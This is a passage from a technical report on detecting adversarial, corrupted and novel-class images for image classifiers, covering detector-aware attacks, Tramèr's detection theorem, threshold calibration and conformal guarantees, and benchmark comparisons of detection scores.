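At 4/255, the detection AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.09 as the weight rose. At 0.09, the detector rated the attacked image as more trustworthy than the clean one in 91% of pairs. But the share of attacks that changed the label also fell, from 98% to 6%, and the AUROC appears to include attacks that didn't change it. At the highest weight, then, the classifier still correctly labelled nearly all the attacked images that the detector missed. Missing them is an error only if the detector is meant to catch all attacks rather than just misclassifications.

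The middle rows suggest that attacks which both fool the classifier and look stable may not be rare. At a weight of 1, 70% of the attacks still changed the label, and detection was already worse than against the unaware attacker. Measuring how often an attack succeeds at both would require the share of images that get a wrong label and also pass a fixed threshold. With an AUROC of 0.67, that share could be large.

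The last column is less reassuring than it looks because it compares attacked images only with one another, while a real threshold is set using clean images. At a weight of 5, most attacked images look more stable than clean ones, so a successful attack could be among the least stable attacked images and still look as stable as a clean image.

Kalita and Singh used 20 steps, three weights and one way of combining the two goals, and they don't claim robustness. Their test shows that an attacker can push this detector's ranking far below chance. Doing so involved a large trade-off for this attack, but the test doesn't show that every attack would face one. A stronger attacker might use more steps or pick a different weight for each image.

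### Training a detector on attacks against itself

One defence against detector-aware attacks is to train on them. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it as a verifier. During training, PGD produces images that fool the classifier and challenge the current verifier, and the verifier learns to give these images their original labels. In use, the detector flags an image when the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's label.

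Their test, published in November 2026, avoids several of the problems above. It attacks each detector through that detector's own score, runs 80 steps for the main attacks, starts from correctly labelled images and keeps only successful attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the MSP, the energy score and a simplified Mahalanobis score all had AUROCs below 0.03, and at least 99% of the attacks got past them. The verifier reached 0.79. With thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean images, these shares of successful attacks got past it:

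| Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as in training | 8/255 per value | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Self-adjusting PGD | 8/255 per value | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then aimed at the detector | 8/255 per value | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner style | L2 size of 3 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier detects attacks much better than the simple scores do, but it still misses more than half of the attacks it was trained to catch. After training on one L∞ attack, it detected the other two almost as well, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN this training hardly helped it detect the L2 attack.

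The size of the budget may explain part of that failure. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are small, so an L2 budget of 3 allows a larger overall change than a limit of 8/255 per value. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels. If the test used them at full size, the L2 budget allowed the smaller change on that dataset, which would fit the much lower figure of 37.6%.

Training on attacks accounts for nearly all of the benefit. In one comparison, leaving it out reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01. It also left the verifier less accurate than the classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images (85.7% versus 93.4%). The classifier still supplies the label, so this doesn't directly lower the system's accuracy, but a less accurate verifier is worse at distinguishing attacks from ordinary images.

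### How much the strength of the attack matters

Two other tests from the same laboratory gave more favourable results. In the paper on vision-language models, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector with simpler ones under detector-aware attacks. Their detector's AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0.82, compared with 0.99 in their standard test, though the two set-ups differ in other ways. A Mahalanobis score reached 0.74 in the same comparison, while the simplified Mahalanobis score in *Learning to Verify* reached only 0.006. The networks and scores differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the attacks also differed in strength.

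The other test covers the case where a company replaces its classifier. A detector that uses the old network's features won't work with the new network's. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the part of the detector that relates layers to one another and train a small adapter for the new network. They ran four detector-aware attacks with a budget of 8/255 on three datasets and three pairs of networks.

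The adapted detector had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector without adaptation. With only 1% of the training data available for the new network, the detector trained from scratch did better, scoring 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the adapted one. The attacks were effective, reducing the classifiers' accuracy from 85% to 9%. At a fixed threshold, the detector was correct 70.8% of the time.

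There are reasons to doubt that 0.877 is close to the worst case. The attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, whereas Kalita and Singh's results changed drastically with the weight. The detector also did worst against the weakest attack:

| Detector-aware attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini and Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
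| Self-adjusting PGD | 100 | 0.912 |

A longer search should evade the detector at least as well, but the extra steps may have gone into making the classifier more wrong. Another warning sign is that the GraphRectify detector was trained only on PGD images aimed at the classifier, never on attacks aimed at the detector. The comparison between the adapted detector and the one trained from scratch may still hold, since both faced the same kinds of attack. The figure of 0.877 is best read as an upper limit on security.

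### Tramèr's theorem

Testers can never be sure they have found the strongest attack. With Tramèr's theorem, introduced in the first section, they can judge a detector's results without running any attack.

In short, call a detector robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and never accepts a wrong label within ε of x. The theorem turns it into a classifier that is right everywhere within ε/2 of x. When the detector rejects an image x̂ in that smaller range, the classifier borrows the label of any accepted image x′ within ε/2 of x̂, of which x itself is one. The triangle inequality shows why the borrowed label is right:

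dist(x, x′) ≤ dist(x, x̂) + dist(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ lies within ε of x. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. A detector that is robust on 75% of images at distance ε therefore gives a classifier that is robust on at least 75% of images at distance ε/2.

The search for x′ makes the classifier inefficient. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

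The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, we can build a detector that rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If this detector accepted a wrongly labeled attacked image within ε of x, every image within ε/2 of the attacked one would have the same wrong label, including the point halfway to x. But that point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector must reject the attacked image.

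### Using the theorem to check a claim

The check takes three numbers from a detector's paper: the classifier's error rate on clean images, the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of attacks it misses. Adding them up counts some images twice, so the result is a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean errors + false alarms + missed attacks)

One CIFAR-10 detector in Tramèr's survey had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% at an L2 budget of 4. By the theorem, these rates imply that a classifier exists with at least 56% accuracy under attacks of size 2, but the best known classifier had 10%. The detector's inventors had tested it with a detector-aware attack, but that attack was probably too weak.

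Another detector implied 75% accuracy at a budget where the best classifier reached 30%. The survey also includes three groups whose methods appear earlier in this report:

| Detector | Test images | Budget for the detector | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 size of 1 | at least 67% | 54% |
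| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Most of the papers that failed the check had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr read their results as covering every attack within the budget, as a claim of robustness would require. The original figures can still be correct for the particular attacks tested.

An implausible result doesn't prove that a detector is broken, because the implied classifier is inefficient and unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, since the robustness of current classifiers seems limited by training data, and the implied classifier needs no more data than the detector used. Later attacks completely broke several of the surveyed detectors.

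The verifier from *Learning to Verify* passes the check comfortably. On CIFAR-10, its classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean images, and its detector flags 5.6% of clean images and misses 57.2% of PGD attacks. Subtracting these errors from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best accuracy at 4/255 in 2021. Passing means only that the claim is believable. The gap suggests that much better detection is possible in principle, since by the reverse theorem the 79% classifier would give an inefficient detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255.

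This calculation can't be done from an AUROC alone, because an AUROC doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses at a particular threshold. The proof also needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the area the attacker has painted over. That measure doesn't obey the inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks such as stickers on a road sign.

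## Setting the threshold and reporting the results

Tramèr's check of a published detector requires the detector's false-alarm rate and the share of attacks it misses. Both depend on the threshold, so it has to be chosen first. Clean images are usually easy to collect, but nobody knows in advance which corruptions and attacks the detector will face. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses only clean images to set its attack detector's threshold, with a target false-alarm rate of 2%.

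### Fixing the threshold on clean images

Set aside n clean images that played no part in training the classifier or building the detector, and compute a score for each, with high scores meaning suspicious. Yun and colleagues give a rule for a chosen false-alarm rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th one as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 1,000 images and α at 5%, k is 951, and 49 calibration images score above the threshold. If a new clean image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the image only if its score ranks in the top 50, which happens with probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This false alarm rate holds however poorly the score separates attacks from clean images. For example, random scores would also give 5% false alarms, though they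 would catch only 5% of attacks.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can miss it by a lot. Yun and colleagues calibrated their layer-comparison detector on 100 random samples of each size:

| Calibration images | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
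| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a stricter threshold, so that the limit holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. With 1,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, 38 images lie above the threshold instead of 49.

Abnormal images hidden in the calibration set also move the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually raise it, so the detector gives fewer false alarms than intended but misses more abnormal images. The opposite can happen if the hidden images have unusually low scores, as attacked images often do when the score relies on the classifier's confidence.

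A simpler mistake is to set the threshold using one score and apply it to another. Kozyra and Reinert describe setting the threshold from a score that can be positive or negative, then flagging an image when the score's absolute value exceeds it. If the scores are symmetric around zero, this doubles the false-alarm rate.

With labelled images, the threshold can instead be set to limit the error rate among accepted images. *ShiftGuard* computes an upper confidence limit on that error rate for each candidate threshold, then picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the limit below the target. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a 5% target, the entropy score accepted 84.8% of test images, of which the classifier misclassified 2.05%. The limit is conservative because it must hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once. Even a threshold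 that accepted no misclassified images would need to accept 171 calibration images to meet the target. With only 250 calibration images, the paper's distance score couldn't meet the target at any threshold.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC needs no threshold, so a paper can report a high AUROC on every test set even if no single threshold works for all of them. Suppose a detector gives clean daytime photographs scores of 0.1 to 0.3 and attacked ones 0.4 to 0.6. At night, clean photographs score 0.5 to 0.7 and attacked ones 0.8 to 0.9. The AUROC is 1 on each test set, but a threshold of 0.35 flags every clean photograph taken at night, and a threshold of 0.75 misses every daytime attack.

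Even when test sets share their clean images, a detector can have a good AUROC and still have a high miss rate. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) compared two detectors of novel-class images for CIFAR-10. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, adjusts the pixels and rescales the logits before computing the MSP. SNGP changes the network so that its features better preserve the distances between images. The table shows the share of novel images that each detector missed when its threshold flagged 5% of clean images.

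| Novel images | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, missed | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half of the house-number images despite an AUROC of 0.899. With a looser threshold, tuned on CIFAR-100, it missed 17% but flagged 19.6% of clean images.

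FPR95 has the same problem if the abnormal images are the positives, because each test set then gets its own threshold, set to catch 95% of its abnormal images. Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors recommend choosing one threshold, using either clean images or a separate set of abnormal ones, and keeping it for every test.

### Pooled averages and base rates

Consider a stream of 10,000 images and two detectors with the same false-alarm rate on clean images. All the rates are illustrative.

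| Images | Number | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 450 (5%) |
| Corrupted | 900 | 360 (40%) | 810 (90%) |
| Attacked | 100 | 80 (80%) | 10 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 890 | 1,270 |

B catches 82% of the 1,000 abnormal images and A only 44%, but B misses 90 of the 100 attacks. This pooled rate mostly measures how well a detector catches corruptions, since nine out of ten abnormal images are corrupted. Averaging the detection rates for corruptions and attacks with equal weight reverses the ranking, with 60% for A and 50% for B, but the number of attacks that get through can't be calculated from that average either.

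A also looks less impressive to the person who reviews its flags. Only 80 of the 890 are attacks, or about one in 11. (The 360 corrupted images are false alarms only if the detector is meant to flag attacks alone.)

Now suppose attacks make up one image in 10,000 and the ratio of clean to corrupted images stays the same. A million images then include 909,000 clean, 90,900 corrupted and 100 attacked images. A flags 81,890, including the same 80 attacks, so a reviewer finds about one attack per 1,000 flags from A, compared with one per 12,700 from B. B's pooled detection rate rises to 90%, while A's falls to 40%. For half of A's flags to be attacks, it could flag only 80 of the 999,900 other images, a false-alarm rate of 0.008%.

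*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Here π is the share of images that the detector should flag, TPR is the share of those images that it flags, and FPR is the share of all other images that it flags. The paper applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated pictures. If 1% of pictures are AI-generated, one detector has a precision of 0.57. An ensemble of several detectors has a precision of only 0.13, because its FPR is 9.4 times as high. Ignoring π when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) discusses for automated inspection.

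The base rate also affects which threshold is best. Yun and colleagues counted a clean image as handled correctly if the classifier labelled it correctly and the detector accepted it. They counted an attacked image as handled correctly if the classifier still labelled it correctly or the detector flagged it. The table gives the share of images handled correctly under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10.

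| False-alarm rate | 1% of images attacked | 10% attacked | 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

When attacks are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters most. Based on its reported accuracy, the classifier alone would handle about 91.8% of images correctly if 1% were attacks, slightly more than it would with the detector at any of these thresholds. But this measure treats rejecting a clean photograph and accepting an attack as equally bad. If accepting an attack does far more harm, the two errors need different weights.

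### When the weather or the camera changes

A detector whose threshold was fixed on clear images raises more false alarms in fog. If detector A checks 10,000 images a day, it flags about 500 when the images are clean and about 4,000 when fog covers the whole view. Real increases can be even larger. Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 79% of pixelated images at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

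The change can be modest. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data in 96 settings, covering images, text and documents. A threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19.4% on test data that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Correcting only the averages of the features didn't help, because their spread had changed too.

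*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) tested MSP, ODIN and ViM on photographs with real changes in lighting and camera settings. The photographs' scores spread over the whole range between those of ordinary and novel-class images, so a threshold that separated those two groups would put some of the changed photographs in each.

One remedy is to calibrate the threshold on all the harmless conditions the detector will encounter. Yun and colleagues tried this with a related score that compares each altered image with its original. A threshold set to flag 5% of noisy images flagged about 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three kinds together brought each rate to between 4.3% and 5.6%. The combined threshold caught 88.4% of attacks, compared with 96.1% for a threshold calibrated on cropped images alone.

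However, pooling the calibration images controls only the average flag rate. If 10% of the images are foggy, a detector can flag 5% of all images by flagging 1% of the clear ones and 41% of the foggy ones. Anyone who cares about fog should check the flag rate on foggy images separately.

### What conformal guarantees assume

The calibration rule at the start of this section belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction. Its guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) describes this informally as data whose distribution stays the same over time. A foggy image after 1,000 clear ones breaks the assumption, because the foggy image always comes last.

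*ConfHit* (2026) describes how to correct for a known change in the mix of images by weighting each calibration image. The weight is the share of such images in the new data divided by their share in the calibration set. If 10% of the calibration photographs show night scenes and the new camera takes half of its pictures at night, each night photograph gets a weight of 5 and each day photograph 0.56. Weighting can't help if the calibration set has no night photographs.

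Kalita and Singh tested a conformal guarantee on corrupted images. They certify an image as "no-flip" if its logit margin exceeds a limit set by the ranking rule above. This is the margin check from the section on attack detectors with a different way of setting the limit. At the 5% level, there is at most a 5% chance that an image is certified and its label still flips under mild alterations.

On clean images, the guarantee held in all 84 runs. At the 5% level, the rule certified 23.2% of images on average, and at most 0.3% of images in any run were both certified and flipped. The classifier was right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others. The certified share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

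When Kalita and Singh applied limits from clean images to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the rule certified only 0.02% to 0.8% of them, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images in the same runs. None of the certified images flipped. The certificate remained safe but covered too few corrupted images to be of much use, probably because corruption shrinks the margins. The guarantee doesn't cover this result, however, and a change that kept margins large while making labels unstable could produce flips.

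Other conformal thresholds fail less safely. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studied prediction sets, short lists of labels meant to include the correct one for 90% of images. With a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs, the lists included the correct label for 68.5% of pixelated images at severity 3, 37.1% of those at severity 5, and 11.3% of images with the strongest shot noise.

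Some thresholds also work on corruptions that weren't used to choose them. Kalita and Singh chose a threshold for a shift alarm on some corruptions and tested it on others. Balanced accuracy, the average of an alarm's accuracies on shifted and unshifted data, was 0.94 for an alarm based on the MSP and 0.76 for one based on how often labels stayed the same.

### Updating the threshold during use

An operator could recalibrate on recent images, but these usually have no labels. A rise in suspicious scores might mean that ordinary images have changed or that more abnormal ones are arriving. Balachandran proves that the two cases can look identical without labels, and calculates the resulting loss.

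Suppose 5% of a stream consists of outliers that look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ordinary images. Together with those ordinary images, which are 10% of the remaining 95%, they make up 14.5% of the stream. The same stream could also arise without any outliers, from a change in the ordinary images. To keep false alarms at 10% in that case, the detector can flag at most 10 of the 14.5 percentage points. It therefore catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the outliers. For a false-alarm limit α and a share of outliers π, the maximum is

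α / (π + α(1 − π))

Balachandran's own method estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers and adjusts the threshold accordingly. It kept the false alarm rate within the 10% limit in all 1,695 tested cases with drifted data, averaging 4.2%. The median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labels would have achieved.

Letting a detector learn from the inputs it flags is riskier. Some detectors store flagged inputs as examples of outliers and compare later inputs with them. In Balachandran's tests with rare outliers that arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were ordinary inputs, and the AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than that of the same detector without updates.

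*ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback instead, updating both the score and the threshold while limiting false alarms. Its guarantee assumes that the kinds of outlier stay the same, and it leaves changes such as noise and resolution to future work.

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, monitors the stream as a whole. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and rises with evidence that the data have changed. If they haven't changed, the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, so reaching 100 is a good reason to raise an alarm. Standard monitors of this type also react to harmless shifts. WATCH adapts to mild shifts by reweighting the calibration data, and raises an alarm when a shift is too severe or the relation between inputs and labels has changed. It needs the correct labels of incoming data, which an unattended camera doesn't provide.

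### A table for reporting results

A useful report uses the same threshold for every condition and states how the tester chose it. The table below does this for detector A, using the same illustrative stream and invented numbers of classification errors. The threshold is the 951st of 1,000 clean calibration scores.

| Condition | Images | Errors without detector | Flagged | Errors among accepted images |
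|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,000 | 4% | 5% (450) | 2% (171 of 8,550) |
| Corrupted | 900 | 30% | 40% (360) | 15% (81 of 540) |
| Attacked | 100 | 95% | 80% (80) | 90% (18 of 20) |
| All | 10,000 | 7.3% | 8.9% (890) | 3.0% (270 of 9,110) |

A real report needs a separate row for each corruption type and severity, and for each attack, with the attack's budget and whether the attacker knew about the detector. It also needs a row for novel-class images, but only their flag rate is informative, because the classifier mislabels every one that the detector accepts.

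The counts matter as much as the percentages, because the 90% error rate among accepted attacks represents only 18 errors in 100 attacks. The last row applies only to this mix of images, but readers with a different mix can recalculate it from the other rows.

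## Running one detector on every kind of input

Few published studies test a detector on clean, corrupted, attacked and novel-class images at a single threshold. The closest studies compute the same detection scores under several conditions and report a separate AUROC for each. This is easier than real use, where all the conditions share one threshold. Even so, scores that perform best under one condition often do worse than random guessing under another.

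### BROAD and its five kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, objected that OOD research mostly tests on novel classes, so its detectors may catch only the surprises that their designers expected. They built a benchmark called BROAD, which takes ImageNet photographs as the ordinary images and adds five kinds of abnormal ones:

- Novel classes come from three datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.
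- Attacked images come from PGD with 40 steps and from AutoAttack, with a budget of about 13/255. The researchers attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, then tested both networks on both sets, so half of the attacks target the other network.
- Generated images come from two programs, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, with 25 images per class from each.
- Corrupted images have blur, noise, snow or changed brightness, always at the highest severity.
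- Two-object images are 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes, such as a banana next to a laptop. No single label is right for them.

The detector had to flag all of these inputs, whether or not the classifier got them wrong. The table gives the AUROCs of five scores on the vision transformer. DICE computes the energy score after removing the less important weights of the last layer.

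| Score | Novel classes | Attacks | Generated | Corruptions | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| DICE | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

An engineer who tested only on corruptions would choose the Mahalanobis score computed over all layers, but that score rated a two-object photograph as more ordinary than a normal photograph in 74% of pairs. Testing only on novel classes would have ruled out DICE, the best of the 17 existing scores on generated images.

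The two-object photographs also differ from ImageNet in style, so the researchers built a control set from the same source with only one relevant object per picture. Most scores on the control set were close to 0.5. The scores therefore respond mainly to the second object.

These columns are also averages, and some combine opposite results. For each kind, the next table gives the MSP's best and worst dataset on the ResNet-50, using only the attacks computed against that network. The last column gives the paper's average over all datasets of that kind.

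| Kind | Best dataset | Worst dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | iNaturalist, 0.88 | ImageNet-O, 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, 0.82 | PGD, 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Generated | Stable Diffusion, 0.70 | BigGAN, 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Corruptions | Noise, 0.95 | Brightness, 0.70 | 0.87 |

The classifier's high confidence on BigGAN's images was justified, since it labelled 89% of them correctly, compared with 74% of real photographs. The score is therefore still a guide to which labels to trust, although it fails to detect generated images.

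The AutoAttack result is harder to trust. AutoAttack includes two variants of PGD, so it should succeed at least as often as PGD, but the ResNet-50's accuracy was 26% under AutoAttack and 2% under PGD. (A summary table in the same paper gives 39% for PGD.) The gap was larger on the transformer, with 51% accuracy under AutoAttack and less than 1% under PGD. Something probably weakened AutoAttack, and the average over attacks makes the MSP look safer than it is.

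Guille-Escuret and colleagues also measured how well the scores detect classification errors. The methods ranked in much the same order as before, so the researchers suggest that detecting shifts and detecting errors may not conflict. Their corruptions make this agreement likely, because the ResNet-50 mislabelled about 77% of the corrupted images at the highest severity. The two rankings no longer agree on ordinary photographs, where the MSP detected the transformer's errors with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the Mahalanobis score over all layers.

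### Sixteen OOD detectors on attacked images

OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for OOD detectors, contains no attacked images. Lorenz and colleagues added some in 2024 and tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that changes one small square of the image by any amount. On ImageNet, the budget for FGSM and PGD was 4/255. The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors on a ResNet-50.

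| Score | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| ViM | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts an image's distance to the whole training set, so it responds less to features that are unusual for every class.

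The Mahalanobis score was the best of all 16 detectors on PGD and on the repainted square, but the worst on FGSM and DeepFool. A paper that tested only PGD could therefore present it as a nearly perfect attack detector. The energy score ranked the PGD image as more ordinary than the clean one in almost every pair, yet a paper that tested only FGSM could recommend it.

The good PGD result also doesn't carry over to novel classes. On that task, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.67 with a ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, the lowest of the six scores compared earlier. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that current detectors do well on attacks or on natural shifts, but rarely on both. (The figures that they print for a transformer are identical to those for a different dataset, which looks like a copying error, so the ResNet results are the safer ones to use.)

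### A score that asks whether a shift matters

Kozyra and Reinert ran one of the broadest recent comparisons to test their own score, TASTE. It should rise only when an image has changed in a way that affects the classifier. For a classifier output f, such as the probability of the predicted class, the score is

r(x) = Δf(x) + s(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The vector s points in the direction that would make the image more typical of the training data. A diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, estimates s. Δf measures the curvature of f. The score averages zero over the training distribution.

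Suppose two-dimensional training data form a standard bell curve around (0, 0) and the correct output is x₂ − x₁. Then s(x) is −x, the output's gradient is (−1, 1) and its curvature is zero. The points (7.07, 7.07) and (7.07, −7.07) are both 10 units from the centre, so a score based on distance gives them the same value. TASTE gives the first point 0, because moving there from the centre leaves the correct output unchanged, and the second 14.1, because it lies in the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

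Kozyra and Reinert's test on handwritten digits worked as intended. Sliding the digits sideways barely changed the accuracy or the average score, while rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the score.

They then compared TASTE with nine other scores on a CIFAR-10 network. The column for small movements covers CIFAR-10-P, a set of gradual changes such as tilting, sliding and slight blur.

| Score | Attacks | Corruptions | Small movements | Novel data | Reported overall |
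|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Energy | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ViM | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| TASTE | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

In this table, TASTE has the highest overall AUROC but the lowest on novel data. None of the scores detects corruptions well, partly because the average includes mild ones that hardly affect the classifier.

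One of the paper's control experiments is the clearest evidence that testing on corruptions alone can mislead. Kozyra and Reinert removed the classifier from their score and kept only the length of s. This scored 0.64 on corruptions, slightly better than every complete method in the comparison, but only 0.45 on novel data, which is worse than guessing.

The attack column depends heavily on the choice of attacks:

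| Attack on CIFAR-10 | MSP | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

TASTE is worse than the MSP on the weaker attacks and far better on the stronger ones. Someone choosing among these three scores would pick Mahalanobis if they tested only FGSM at 8/255, but TASTE if they tested only AutoAttack at 8/255.

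On ImageNet, Kozyra and Reinert dropped the curvature term because computing it for a thousand classes would take too long. They tested one version that uses only the predicted class and another that adds up the 50 highest and 50 lowest class responses. Adding up all the responses would always give zero, because the probabilities sum to one. The comparison also included SCOPED, which uses a diffusion model to measure the shape of the training distribution.

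| Score | Attacks | Novel data | Reported overall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 6 ms |
| ViM | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 105 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 138 ms |
| SCOPED | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 157 ms |
| TASTE, predicted class | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 122 ms |
| TASTE, 100 classes | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 124 ms |

ViM is the best score on novel data but does much worse than guessing on attacks, while SCOPED is the best on attacks but does slightly worse than guessing on novel data. Testing each only on the inputs it detects best would have hidden these failures. The 100-class version of TASTE has the advantage of avoiding both extremes, but it takes about 20 times as long as the MSP.

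The ImageNet comparison doesn't include corruptions such as fog or noise. Its novel data are also fairly easy to spot. They include house numbers, scenes and textures, all enlarged to the size of ImageNet photographs, so a detector may respond to the blur from enlarging as well as to the content. This could explain why the Mahalanobis score reached 0.93 here but only 0.67 on OpenOOD's novel classes with the same type of network.

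### Consistency under noise, attacks and novel data

Kalita and Singh (October 2026) asked when it helps to check whether a prediction is stable under small changes to the image. Their consistency score uses the six mild changes mentioned earlier, which include blur, rotation and JPEG compression. It averages the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the average change in the top probability. If the label stays the same under five of the six changes and the top probability changes by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or 0.87.

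The researchers wrote down five predictions before running the tests on attacks and novel data. They expected consistency to beat confidence on attacked images but not on novel ones. The table gives average AUROCs for 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Feature drift measures how far the six changes move the image's features.

| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
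|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Feature drift | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

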